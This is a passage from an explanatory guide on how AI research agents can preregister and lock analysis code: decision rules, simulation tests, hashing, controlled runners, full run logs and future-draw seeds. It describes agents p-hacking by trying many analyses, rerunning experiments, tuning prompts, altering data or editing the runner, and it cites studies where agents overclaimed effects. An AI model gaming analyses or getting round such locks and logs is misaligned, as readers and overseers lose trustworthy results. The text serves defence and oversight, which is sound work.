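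Lakens and DeBruine also state their rule in a sentence that does not quite match their code. According to the sentence, the prediction is corroborated if at least one effect is above zero and neither is statistically smaller than 0.2. Suppose the interval for trust ran from 0.3 to 0.9 and the interval for repayment from −0.4 to 0.1. The code would return "corroborate" because of the trust result, but under the sentence the prediction would not be corroborated, because the effect on repayment is statistically smaller than 0.2. The two versions agree on the real data, so the mismatch did not affect the result. It does show how easily prose and code can diverge, even in a paper about stating hypotheses precisely.

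An earlier draft on the project's website, *machine readable*, contains another error. It marks as false the statement that the upper limit for repayment exceeds 0.2, although it gives that limit as 0.43. The accepted version corrects the error, which did not change the verdict. Such errors are a good reason to have the program compute each step of the verdict instead of having someone type it in.

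Writing the rule as code also forces the author to deal with overlapping conditions. *Preregistration and Transparency* gives the example of testing the hypothesis that films with Brad Pitt and films with Edward Norton get equally good ratings. A significant result supports the hypothesis if the test is for a difference smaller than half a point on a ten-point scale, and counts against it if the test is for a difference other than zero. If the difference is real but tiny, both tests can be significant. In the example, this case counts as falsification, but a program that checked for support first and stopped there would return the opposite verdict. A reviewer should therefore check what happens when more than one condition holds.

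Lakens and DeBruine accept that careful wording could achieve some of the same improvements, and that a machine-readable prediction can still be foolish. They also expect some researchers to find that they cannot say which results would falsify their prediction. They regard this as a benefit, because those researchers may not be ready to test a hypothesis and could estimate the effect size instead.

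### The running example as a program

The plan to compare training method A with baseline B left six choices open. This pseudocode, a simplified program for human readers, settles all six and adds a decision rule:

```
SEEDS     = 1 to 10
MIN_PAIRS = 8
MARGIN    = 1.0        # smallest lead that matters, in points

score(run):
    if run crashed: return MISSING      # divergence is not a crash
    answers = answers from the last checkpoint
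    return 100 * correct answers / all test questions

planned_analysis(runs):
    differences = empty list
    for each seed in SEEDS:
        a = score(run of A with this seed)
        b = score(run of B with this seed)
        if a or b is MISSING: skip this seed
        otherwise: add (a - b) to differences
    if there are fewer than MIN_PAIRS differences:
        return "inconclusive"
    low, high = two-sided 95% t-interval for the mean difference
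    if high < MARGIN: return "contradicted", low, high
    if low > 0:       return "supported", low, high
    return "inconclusive", low, high

if the folder "runs" exists:
    data = load_runs("runs")     # stops unless all 20 records exist
otherwise:
    data = simulate_data()
    print "WARNING: SIMULATED DATA"
print report_analysis(planned_analysis(data))
```

The first line sets the number of seeds. The `score` function defines a failed run, the checkpoint and the metric. The loop pairs the runs by seed, and the interval corresponds to a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level. If A crashes on seed 4, the program also drops B's run on that seed, a case the careful prose plan did not cover. The loader requires a record of all 20 runs, including any that crashed, so the program cannot produce a result after five seeds.

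The decision rule follows the pattern of Lakens and DeBruine. The prediction is "contradicted" if the whole interval for A's lead is below one point. It is "supported" if the whole interval is above zero and its upper end is at least one point. A stricter rule could require the whole interval to be above one point, which would take a larger lead or more seeds.

When one of A's ten runs diverged and scored 20, the prose plan let an agent report either a lead or a deficit for A. The program always keeps that run, which gives an interval from −13.0 to 7.8 and a fixed verdict of "inconclusive". That verdict may not be the most useful one, because the diverged run widens the interval enough to hide A's consistent lead in the other nine. The author might prefer to report the number of diverged runs as a separate outcome. An agent that included a diverged run in its simulated data would notice this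 problem in time to change the plan.

Pseudocode still has some of the vagueness of prose. "Crashed" could include a job that reached its time limit, and "correct answers" depends on how the program reads the model's output. Only the runnable code, together with everything it relies on, settles these questions.

### What else the commitment must fix

The result depends on more than the analysis program. If an agent registers the program but can still change the prompts or the scoring, it can keep adjusting them until the frozen analysis produces a favorable result. The table lists what an agent should fix in advance.

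| Item | What to register |
|---|---|
| Raw-data loader | File names, formats, codes for missing values, and every step from the raw files to the analysed data |
| Exclusions | The treatment of crashed runs and of refused, malformed or filtered answers |
| Software environment | The operating system, programming language and packages, with their versions |
| Random seeds | Seeds for training, for sampling answers and for any random step in the analysis |
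| Model versions | The exact identifier of each hosted model, or a fingerprint of the weights of a downloaded one |
| Prompts | The full text, including system instructions, examples and the source of any retrieved documents |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar controls, plus limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Answer parser | The code that extracts an answer from the model's text, and what it does when it finds none |
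| Scorer model | The version, prompt and settings of any model that grades answers, and a rule for refusals and disagreements |

Most of the items about models come from Vaccaro's template for experiments on agents, but they also apply when an agent runs an experiment that calls a model. Vaccaro's template is a form, so someone could write down a temperature of 0 while the program uses 0.7. In a code commitment, the agent can avoid this mismatch by registering the settings in one file that the program reads when it runs.

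The plan should specify the exact model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", because "GPT-4" covers several models. Providers may also change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the access date and saving every input and output. For a downloaded model, the researcher can register a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. The record should also include any quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory).

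Refusals are easy to overlook. If a model declines to answer a question, the program can exclude the question, ask again, fill in a value or treat the refusal as its own category. These choices can change the result substantially, particularly if one method makes the model refuse more often. Limits on tokens and time also matter, since one condition may do better only because it gets more room to reason.

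The software environment matters because old code often fails to run or gives different numbers. Peikert and colleagues cite a check of 62 Registered Reports, articles that journals accept in principle before the results exist. Thirty-seven came with analysis scripts, but only 31 of the scripts ran without an error, and the checkers could reproduce the results of only 21 articles in a reasonable time. Registering the code does not prevent these problems on its own. Another team that had preregistered its code found after publication that part of the code gave different test statistics from those in the article.

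As a remedy, Peikert and colleagues recommend a container, a package that holds the analysis together with all the software it needs. Theirs includes an operating system and 192 R packages, and takes up 1.35 gigabytes. The instructions for building it fit in a text file of under two kilobytes, but they work only while outside websites keep supplying the old software versions, so Peikert and colleagues advise storing the full container too. Similarly, a fixed random seed gives the same numbers only if the random-number generator stays the same.

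The frozen files contain no record of how the agent arrived at them. It may have tried fifteen prompts in a pilot and registered the one that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro considers such piloting a legitimate part of experimental design, but asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. An agent can do this by registering its full pilot logs with the program.

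### Whether agents remove the cost

Registering code was already an old idea in 2021, and the OSF suggested that researchers upload scripts with their plans, but few did. Peikert and colleagues skimmed the first 300 results of a Google Scholar search for preregistrations and code, and found close to a dozen published articles that had registered some form of script. The search was informal, so it only roughly indicates how rare the practice was then.

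Peikert and colleagues suspect that researchers avoided registering code because it was an extra step outside their normal work. Turning the preregistration into a draft of the paper helps, because there is no separate document to write. But their method requires version control, containers and simulated data, which many researchers never learned to use. They suggest that those who struggle with simulation bring in a statistician as a co-author. Lakens and DeBruine admit that their format, too, requires programming knowledge and practice in stating explicit criteria.

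Agents can do much of this work, since those that can run a campaign like Athanor's can also write a data loader and build a container. Fujimura's agent already went part of the way to a code commitment. But agents will not necessarily register code just because they can write it, and *ReplicatorBench* called for only a written form from its agents.

Some of the work does not become easier. An agent cannot write a correct loader for a file whose format it doesn't know. Peikert and colleagues had this problem with their own example and added code for the gender and questionnaire columns after opening the data. Programming skill also doesn't determine how large method A's lead must be to matter. If A doubles the cost of training, a one-point gain may not be worth having, so someone who knows what the method is for has to choose the margin and explain it.

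Code also takes longer to review. A reviewer can read a prose plan in a few minutes, but a code commitment may run to hundreds of lines. Lakens and DeBruine's software can produce a readable summary of the hypotheses, criteria and verdicts, but the researchers using it write the descriptions, so a reviewer still has to check them against the code. A quicker check is to run the program on a few made-up datasets for which the right verdict is obvious and see whether it returns that verdict.

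## Testing the program on simulated data

Measuring how often random variation makes the program give a wrong result takes thousands of simulated experiments, not a handful of made-up datasets. An agent can usually run the simulations in minutes, before it registers the program, when mistakes are still easy to fix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by contrast, the researchers discovered an implementation error in some of their registered forecasts about GPT-5.4 Thinking only after seeing the outcomes.

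To test the program that compares training methods A and B, the agent needs a simulator that produces 20 run records. Suppose each seed shifts the scores of A and B by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. A's lead over B also varies from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The author sets the true average lead and changes it from test to test.

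### Running the program and recovering a known lead

The first test is whether the program runs from the raw files to the printed verdict. The simulator should write files in the same format as the real ones, because starting from a tidy table would leave the data loader untested.

Even a simple test on simulated data requires decisions that a prose plan can leave open. LMU Open Science Center's *Simulating data to check or preregister code* gives the example of a plan to study smoking and lung cancer with "logistic regression, adjusting for confounders". Anyone who simulates data for this plan has to decide which confounders to include and how to code each one. However, a program that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing.

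The second test is whether the program recovers an effect the author put into the data. Suppose A's true lead is 2 points and the agent simulates 2,000 experiments. The average estimate should fall between about 1.97 and 2.03. It will be about −2 if the program subtracts A from B by mistake, or about 0.02 if the program doesn't convert fractions to percentages.

The agent should also check that the 95% interval contains the true lead in about 95% of the experiments. Suppose the loader sorts A's files as 1, 10, 2, 3 and B's as 1, 2, 3, 4, then pairs them in that order. The effects of the seeds still cancel out in the average, so the average estimate is still 2. But most pairs combine different seeds, which makes the differences look far more variable than they are. The intervals become much too wide and contain the true lead almost every time.

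This test can also expose a poor method in a program that has no bugs. Peikert and colleagues published simulation code for their personality example. Readers can use it to confirm that the t-test gives unbiased effect sizes, while the rank-based alternative overestimates them when the data are skewed.

### The false-positive rate

For the third test, the author sets the true lead to zero. The program uses a two-sided 95% interval, so the interval should exclude zero in about 5% of simulated experiments, split evenly between errors favouring A and errors favouring B. The program should therefore return "supported" in only about 2.5% of cases, and an author who expected 5% might mistake the lower rate for a bug.

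The simulated rate also varies by chance. If the true rate is p and the agent runs n simulations, the estimate falls within

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

in about 95% of cases. For a true rate of 5% and 2,000 simulations, that range is 4.0% to 6.0%.

Suppose the program tests two checkpoints of each run and keeps the more significant result. If the two tests are independent, its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and the error will almost certainly show up in 2,000 simulations. Two checkpoints of the same run usually give similar scores, so the real rate would be lower. Even at 7%, the estimated rate would fall above the expected range about 96% of the time.

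With only 100 simulations, a correct program can produce an estimate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9.3%, so the check would miss the program whose true rate is 9.75% about half the time.

A correct program will still give a result outside the range about one time in 20. An agent that gets 6.3% should run a larger simulation, since 20,000 experiments narrow the range to 4.7–5.3%. It should not keep repeating the 2,000 experiments with new random numbers until a result falls inside the range, because that is p-hacking.

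The same test works when the analysis includes an agent's judgement. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly stock returns and eight candidate predictors. In the 110 datasets where nothing predicted the returns, the agents still claimed that they could beat a simple forecast 16% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed statistical test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% reported an effect in 8% of these datasets. With 110 datasets, a true rate of 5% could produce an observed rate of about 1% to 9%, so the fixed test may have been working correctly, but the agents' rates are too high to be explained by chance. Liu had not given the agents a significance level, so their rates reflect their own standards of evidence.

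### Power

A program that always returns "inconclusive" has a false-positive rate of zero, so the fourth test measures power, the chance that the program finds an effect of a given size. Liu's second experiment shows why both tests are necessary. He told three of the agents to report a finding only if it would be significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%. But when a weak predictor existed, GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate fell from 59% to 6%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 74% to 45%.

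For the program that compares A and B, the verdicts under the assumptions above would be:

| A's true lead | Supported | Inconclusive | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 68% | 29% |
| 1 point | 29% | 68% | 2.5% |
| 2 points | 80% | 20% | Under 0.1% |

The author decided that the smallest lead that matters is one point, but with ten seeds the program would find support for such a lead only 29% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80%, which would take 34 seeds. An author who can run only ten could still do the experiment, but should state in the plan that it can reliably detect only leads of about two points or more.

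The power also depends on how much A's lead varies between seeds, which the author had to guess. If the true lead is one point, the power is 80% with a standard deviation of 1 and about 11% with a standard deviation of 4. The agent should report the power for several plausible standard deviations, because choosing only the most convenient one would make almost any experiment look adequate.

Registering the simulation lets others check these numbers. Peikert and colleagues cite a review that could reproduce only 34 of 174 power analyses in preregistrations.

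### Ugly data

Real data contain crashed runs, empty files and other problems that a simple simulator leaves out, so the fifth test adds them to the simulated data. For most of these problems, one example with a known right answer is enough.

If A crashes on three seeds, seven pairs remain, which is below the minimum of eight, so the program should return "inconclusive". If a run finishes but its answer file is empty, the author has to choose whether the program counts it as a crash or gives it a score of zero.

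The result for ties is more surprising. If A and B have exactly the same score on all ten seeds, the interval runs from zero to zero, which is entirely below one point, so the program returns "contradicted". But ten exact ties almost certainly mean that the loader read the same files for both methods, so the program should stop with an error. R's t-test function does stop with an error. Some other software returns "not a number", and because every comparison with that value is false, the program would return "inconclusive".

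Crashes that depend on the scores need a full simulation. Suppose the methods are equally good, but A always crashes on the two seeds where it would have done worst against B. Eight pairs remain, so the program continues, and A appears to lead by about 0.6 points on average. A simulator that crashes runs at random would not reveal this bias. The author could make the number of crashes a separate outcome, or have the program return "inconclusive" if one method crashes more often than the other.

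### Simulating the whole design

Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, turned this kind of testing into a general method with free software, DeclareDesign. Researchers describe their study in code as four parts:

- **Model:** how the world might work. In the running example, this covers the luck of each seed and the size and variability of A's lead.
- **Inquiry:** the question, written so that the model gives it a true answer. Here it is A's average lead over B.
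- **Data strategy:** how the researchers select, treat and measure things. The agent trains both methods on ten seeds and scores the last checkpoint.
- **Answer strategy:** the analysis that turns the data into an answer.

The software runs the four parts repeatedly and compares each answer with the true value to estimate the power, the bias (the average error) and the coverage (how often the interval contains the true value). Peikert and colleagues' simulation function roughly covers the model and the data strategy, and their analysis function is the answer strategy. The inquiry is the main addition, since it requires researchers to write down what they want to estimate separately from how they estimate it.

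This separation can expose a question that has no clear answer. Blair and colleagues rebuilt the design of a study in Uganda that tested whether community monitoring of health services reduced child mortality and increased children's weight. Some children would have died without the programme, so they have no untreated weight to compare against. If the programme saves the least healthy children, comparing the survivors in each group makes its effect on weight look too small. The same problem arises when training runs crash, because a crashed run has no score. The author could define "A's average lead" over only the seeds where neither method crashes, or assign a score to crashed runs.

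Blair and colleagues also found that underpowered studies exaggerate effects. Under their assumptions, a statistically significant result from the Ugandan design would on average overstate the effect on mortality by a factor of two and the effect on weight by a factor of four. The ten-seed experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree. If A's true lead is one point, the experiments that return "supported" show an average lead of about 1.7 points.

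An ordinary power calculator can't do most of this testing. In 2017, Blair and colleagues examined 30 tools for planning studies, most of them power calculators. For an experiment in which the chance of treatment differed between groups of participants, 28 could calculate the power of the simplest analysis, but none could calculate the bias or coverage of any analysis. Power alone can be misleading, because one analysis in this example had higher power partly because it underestimated its uncertainty.

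In *Better pre-analysis plans through design declaration and diagnosis*, the same researchers argue, as Peikert and colleagues do, for running a plan to check that it is complete. They add that simulation can reveal variables a team had not planned to collect, while there is still time to collect them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman goes further and regards simulation as the main benefit of preregistering his own work, for reasons unrelated to p-hacking. To simulate data, he has to imagine a specific world, including the size of the effect and how much it varies, and then check whether his analysis can recover what he put in. He compares the simulation to an architect's scale model. He began simulating data this way after earlier projects in which he collected data and then didn't know what to do with them.

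An agent that tests its program on simulated data gets most of the benefit to its own planning before it registers anything, even if it keeps the simulations private. But readers still need the dated record. Gelman, for example, finds other people's preregistrations useful because he can compare them with the published papers.

### Shuffled, pilot and dummy data

Inventing realistic data is hard, so researchers sometimes use a substitute. The substitutes differ in how much they reveal about the real results.

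| Data | What it can test | What it reveals about the real results |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy data (the right columns, arbitrary values) | Whether the program runs | Nothing |
| Simulated data with a chosen effect | All five tests, under the author's assumptions | Nothing |
| Shuffled real data | Real formats and missing-value codes, and the false-positive rate | The distribution of each variable, and sometimes the result itself |
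| Pilot data | Real formats, crash rates and rough variability | A small preview of the result |

Shuffling means collecting the real data first, then randomly reordering the values in each column independently of the other columns. Peikert and colleagues recommend this as the simplest alternative to simulation. It destroys any relationship between the variables but keeps quirks in the values, such as the income code 999,996 in the immigration data.

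The layout of the file determines whether shuffling hides the result. If one column names the method and another gives the score, shuffling either column breaks the link between them. But if A's scores are in one column and B's in another, shuffling within each column leaves its average unchanged, so anyone can still calculate A's exact lead. For paired data, it is better to swap the labels "A" and "B" at random within each seed. This preserves the pairing and hides which method won, although it still shows how large the differences are. Someone other than the agent should swap the labels and keep the original file where the agent can't access it.

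Shuffled data can also test an agent's whole analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. They ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data for each question, and it answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). On five datasets, the agent consistently leaned towards "yes" on the real data and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data. On a sixth, about schools in California, it leaned towards "yes" with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled data. A single run on that dataset could have looked convincing. Rewolinski and colleagues observed that agents read too much into non-significant estimates and chose whichever test was most favourable.

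Pilot data are riskier than simulated data because they come from the real experiment and may show which method is ahead. Peikert and colleagues advise researchers to disclose any exposure to real data and never to include pilot data in the final analysis. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of a language model's internals, reserved some data points for piloting and used only those points to correct an error in its design. An agent comparing A and B could do the same by piloting on seeds 101 to 103 and leaving seeds 1 to 10 untouched.

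Small pilots estimate variability poorly. If A's lead has a standard deviation of 2 points across three pilot seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 13 points, assuming the leads are normally distributed. A pilot this small can show that the loader works but not whether ten seeds are enough.

### Assumptions that the simulator and the analysis share

Simulated data contain only what their author put in. If the same agent writes the simulator and the analysis, it may make the same mistake in both, and tests on the simulated data may not reveal it.

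Suppose the agent saves money by training only five seeds and scoring each model twice. This gives ten differences between A and B, which its analysis treats as independent. If the two scores for each model are nearly identical, there are effectively only five independent differences, and the false-positive rate is about 21%. But if the agent's simulator also draws ten independent differences, the simulated false-positive rate will be 5%, because the simulator makes the same wrong assumption as the analysis.

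Blair and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can choose inputs so that a design passes any test. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) similarly argues that undisclosed changes to a simulation comparing statistical methods can make any method look superior, and it recommends registering the simulation protocol. An agent should likewise register its simulator alongside the program, including the settings it tried and rejected.

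A simulator can also contain patterns that its author never intended. In an earlier version of Liu's experiment, the simulated returns drew on a limited pool of real values, so some sequences repeated. Some of the agents' forecasting models used these repeats to predict the next return. Liu therefore based the main error rates on a different simulator.

One remedy is for someone who has not seen the analysis program to write the simulator from the prose plan and a description of how the experiment produces its data. In the five-seed example, a second author who knew that each model had two scores would probably simulate five models first, and the test would show the inflated rate.

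The best evidence for this remedy comes from ordinary software testing. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write short programs and kept those with faults that were not too obvious. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the problem. Writing a simulator is a different task, but the same kind of contamination seems likely.

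Independence helped, but the independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that models caught more faults when they worked out the expected results from a plain-language specification, but that people still had to check those results. A second copy of the same model may miss the same errors as the first. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), tests written by language models tend to mirror the models' own error patterns. It therefore makes sense to have a different model, or a person who knows how the experiment works, write the simulator.

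A reviewer can also choose stress cases after the author has finished the program. The reviewer might make A crash more often than B, give a few seeds extreme scores, or make some runs depend on each other. Every analysis fails under some conditions, so the program doesn't have to pass every case. But the author should fix failures that could plausibly occur in the real experiment, or report them as limitations.

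Real data with a known answer avoid the simulator's assumptions. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), written for brain imaging, recommends running the unchanged analysis on several kinds of test data, including simulated data and unrelated real data such as scans of people at rest. For a comparison of training methods A and B, one can do two sets of runs with B, label one set "A", and check that the program finds no difference. Estimating a false-positive rate this way takes many runs, so it suits experiments whose runs take little compute. The test also can't reveal a fault that affects only the real A, such as an output limit that cuts off its longer answers.

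Finally, a reviewer can plant defects to check whether the tests catch them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses this method to evaluate AI systems that audit research. It takes 50 claims from each research agent's work, corrupts some, and counts how many of those the auditor labels as misrepresented. For an analysis program, the reviewer makes a copy, adds one fault at a time, such as a reversed subtraction or mismatched seeds, and checks that at least one test fails. If the fault is keeping the better of two checkpoints and every test still passes, the simulator may be generating only one checkpoint per run.

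## Locking the program and controlling its one run

A program that has passed its tests can still change before it runs on the real data. To rule that out, a reader needs a hash of the registered files, a date from a clock the agent doesn't control, and a runner that will not start any other version.

### Hash, timestamp and runner

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If the agent lowers the smallest lead that matters from 1.0 to 0.9 points, the hash changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same hash. The agent can list every file's hash in a manifest and then hash the manifest, so one line identifies the whole set.

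The manifest should also cover the software environment, so it needs the container's hash. A label such as "analysis:latest" is not enough, because the container's owner can later attach it to a different container.

A hash doesn't include a date. Git, the usual version-control software, dates each saved version by the clock on the user's computer, which the user can set back. The agent should therefore send the hash to an outside service that records when it arrived. Sending only the hash also lets the agent keep the plan private for a while, as long as it eventually publishes the hashed files.

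The runner then compares the files on the machine with the registered ones:

```
manifest = download the manifest from the registry
for each file in the manifest:
    if sha256(local file) differs: stop
if any local file is missing from the manifest: stop
if the container's hash differs: stop
if the log contains a completed run: stop
write "started" to the log
run the program in the container
write the hash of the output to the log, then publish the output
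```

The check for unlisted files prevents the program from loading an extra settings file that nobody registered. The real data need a separate folder because their hashes don't exist at registration.

Locking the program and limiting it to one run only works if the agent cannot edit the runner or its log. An agent with full control of the machine could delete the checks, so the runner should belong to another account whose password the agent doesn't have.

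### Repositories, archives and registries

| Where the agent puts the program | What a reader can confirm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public code repository, such as GitHub | Which changes led to the registered version | The owner can backdate versions, rewrite the history or delete everything |
| Archive, such as Zenodo | The archive held these files by a certain date | The files may include no hypothesis, and the depositor types in the displayed "publication date" |
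| Registry, such as the OSF | The hypothesis, plan and attached files existed together by a certain date | The registration may stay hidden for a time under an embargo |

Peikert and colleagues recommend using a Git tag to label the version that served as the preregistration. The owner can move a tag, so the registration should quote the commit hash. On Zenodo, a reviewer should check when the archive created the record, not the publication date at the top of the page.

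The three work well together. The agent can develop the program in a repository, deposit the final version in an archive, and register the hypothesis along with the archive's permanent identifier and the hash. But even together, they cannot show whether the agent had already seen the data.

### Why the agent should not hold the data

If the 20 training runs for methods A and B are already on the agent's disk, the agent can try all 64 programs that fit the original prose plan, pick the one that gives the most favourable result, register it, wait for the timestamp and start the runner. The result would be p-hacked even though every hash matched.

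An agent that holds the data can also change them. The registered loader stops unless it finds all 20 records, but it can't detect whether the agent replaced a diverged run with a better one.

Either the data must not exist until the program is locked, or someone else must keep them. Health researchers and statistical agencies already have systems of the second kind, which they built mainly to protect privacy.

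### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the health records of more than 99% of people in England without seeing any individual's record. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, researchers write code on their own computers, test it on dummy data, upload it to GitHub and submit it through a website. The platform then runs the code inside the data centre, and the researchers can view tables and graphs in a secure tool called Airlock. At least two trained people check any output for identifying details before it leaves.

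The platform generates the dummy data independently of the real records, so researchers gain nothing by tuning an analysis to the dummy data. However, Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OpenSAFELY* that dummy data don't show how the real variables relate to each other or whether a study is feasible.

Researchers can access the records only through OpenSAFELY, so the platform can log every line of code that anyone runs on them. According to its public overview, the permanent logs show who submitted each request and when, and who released the outputs. Researchers may keep their code private during development, but must publish it when they share results or within 12 months of first running any code on the real data, whichever comes first. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform had shared their code by January 2024, compared with under 0.5% in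 medical research generally.

OpenSAFELY lets researchers run an analysis more than once. The instructions in its *Jobs site* set no limit on repeats and include an option to force earlier steps to run again. OpenSAFELY's *Event log* for 4 to 12 September 2025 lists 25 requests, of which 11 had failed. Six of the 25 came from one project, on winter pressures in primary care, and four of those succeeded. Researchers may have innocent reasons to run code again, such as fixing a bug or adding the next step of the analysis. But they see their results in Airlock before they ask for a release, and many outputs are never released. They could therefore revise an analysis after an unwelcome result, and a reviewer would notice only by comparing the logged versions of the code.

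Nab and colleagues say that the public log discourages such searching, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. The same program can give slightly different numbers when rerun a week later, because one of the two main databases is rebuilt from the patient records every week. The log therefore needs to record the version of the data as well as the version of the code.

With so many failed requests, a literal rule of one run would be too strict for most research. A better rule is to allow an agent one run that returns estimates. If the program crashes before returning any, the runner can report the error without showing any results, and the agent can propose a fix as a dated amendment.

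### Validation servers

A validation server works in a similar way, except that researchers develop their code on synthetic data modelled on the confidential data. The U.S. Census Bureau offers this for two datasets, one linking survey answers to tax and benefit records and the other covering businesses. For the business data, the bureau's *Validating Results* accepts only programs that are written in the statistical packages SAS or Stata and already run without errors. Bureau staff review the output before releasing it. For the survey data, the bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* announced a new process for access and validation in July 2024 and warned of initial delays.

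The delays discourage casual repeats, because researchers are unlikely to try 64 programs if they must wait weeks for each result from the real data. An automated server would remove that deterrent. *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype* (Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes one for American tax data, to which approved researchers would submit analyses they had debugged on a synthetic file.

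The prototype, which the Urban Institute is developing, also limits repeats in another way. It adds random noise to each result and gives researchers a privacy budget. Each analysis uses part of the budget, and a smaller share means more noise. Under the simplest accounting, a researcher who splits the budget evenly over ten analyses gets ten times as much noise in each as someone who uses it all on one. The budget is meant to protect taxpayers, but it also means that researchers who search through specifications get noisier results.

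Synthetic data are a worse basis than dummy data for committing to analysis code in advance. They imitate the relationships in the real data, so a researcher can tune a program until it gives a favourable result on the synthetic file, and that result may well carry over to the real data. A dated registration would not reveal the tuning. A research agent should get dummy files with the right format, and its simulator should be based on assumptions about the experiment, not on a model fitted to the real results.

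An AI laboratory could copy the arrangement without a national data centre. A separate service would store the training runs where only the runner could read them. The agent would submit its program and receive the verdict and the interval. This protects existing data, but the agent may also be able to produce new data.

### A complete log of every run

If methods A and B are equally good, the program returns "supported" in 2.5% of experiments. Locking the code doesn't prevent an agent from repeating the whole experiment, and an agent that runs it up to ten times has a 22% chance of getting that verdict at least once, even though it uses exactly the registered program each time.

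Statisticians have the same problem when they use simulations to compare methods. COS, the non-profit that runs the OSF, now offers a preregistration template for such studies. The template follows the ADEMP framework (aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures).

The most direct remedy is to log every run, including pilots, crashes and runs that the agent stopped early, since the agent could abandon an experiment whenever A falls behind. Each entry should give the time, seed, model version and outcome, along with hashes of the program, its settings and its output.

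The computing system, not the agent, should write the log. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry visibly breaks the chain. Someone could still rebuild the whole chain, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.

A reviewer can compare the log with the computing provider's bill. If 20 training runs take four hours each, the provider should charge for about 80 hours plus the time used by the logged pilots. A bill for 400 hours would suggest that the agent ran the experiment about five times. This check fails if the agent has a second account or a computer that nobody monitors.

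An experiment with extra runs can still be valid if the log contains all of them. With five complete repeats, a reader could apply the Bonferroni correction and use a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Pooling all 100 training runs would usually waste less information, but the reader would still need to adjust the cut-off if the agent decided after each repeat whether to continue.

### A seed from a future event

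The log depends on someone recording everything. A random seed that nobody could know in advance gives some protection even if the records are incomplete. The simulation template suggests tying the seed to a future event, such as a lottery draw.

For the comparison of A and B, the registration could name one lottery and one draw, a week after the registration date. It would also give a formula for turning the result into ten seeds:

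`seed i = first 8 characters of sha256(winning numbers + "-" + i)`

Each seed is then one of about 4.3 billion possible values, and anyone can recompute it from the published numbers. The agent is extremely unlikely to have tried these seeds before the draw. The registration must specify how to write the winning numbers and what to do if the organisers cancel the draw. Otherwise the agent could try several formats or lotteries.

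A reviewer should rerun at least one seed to check that it produced the reported data. This is easy for most simulations, which give identical output if the software is the same. It is harder for large training runs, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow during training. Providers of hosted models may not let users fix a seed. In that case, the agent could use the draw to choose 500 test questions from a pool of 10,000, and a reviewer can verify that selection exactly.

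The future seed prevents the agent from choosing a lucky sample beforehand. It doesn't prevent the agent from rerunning the experiment with changed settings after the draw, so the runner and the log remain necessary. It also doesn't help if the agent has spent weeks finding a prompt that pushes a model towards the desired answer, because that prompt will probably work with the new seed too.

### Registering for the next language model

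Thomas and colleagues deal with tuned prompts by testing them on a model released after registration. Researchers finalise their procedure on current models, then register it with a set of eligible future models. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered procedure on it.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on criteria such as price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The registration should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or the chosen model fails the checks. In their experiment, they reran each unusable answer once with the same settings and discarded a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable.

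They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries that people had kept on consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

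Thomas and colleagues applied 11 configurations to 20 models from four companies. Some configurations used leading instructions, and others changed the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration crossed the threshold on the next model released.

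| Test | Successful hacks | Survived on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The first two rows include the preregistered run. Thomas and colleagues registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, only one still worked on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result fits the larger sample.

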